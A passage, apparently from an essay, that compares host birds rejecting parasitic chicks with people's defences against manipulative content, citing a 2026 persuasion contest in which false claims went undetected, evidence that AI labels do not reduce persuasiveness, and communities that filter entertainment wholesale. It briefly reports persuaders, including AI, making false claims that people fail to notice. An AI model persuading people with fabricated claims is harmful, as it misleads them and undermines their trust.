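| Exaggeration at which rejection pays, in standard deviations | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

If people behaved like these hosts, a flood of manipulative content would make itself less effective, because general suspicion would become worthwhile. That suspicion would also hurt honest creators whose work happened to be striking.

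However, hosts can do this only if they can tell the parasite from their own chick. If they can't, suspicion doesn't help them, however common parasites become. People may have the same difficulty with persuaders. In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

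The communities that Miller describes avoid this problem by keeping out most entertainment without judging each item. This can work against new tactics without waiting for genes to change. But members also miss entertainment they would have valued, and the approach works less well if schools, employers and public services start to require AI systems, as Kulveit and colleagues think they might.
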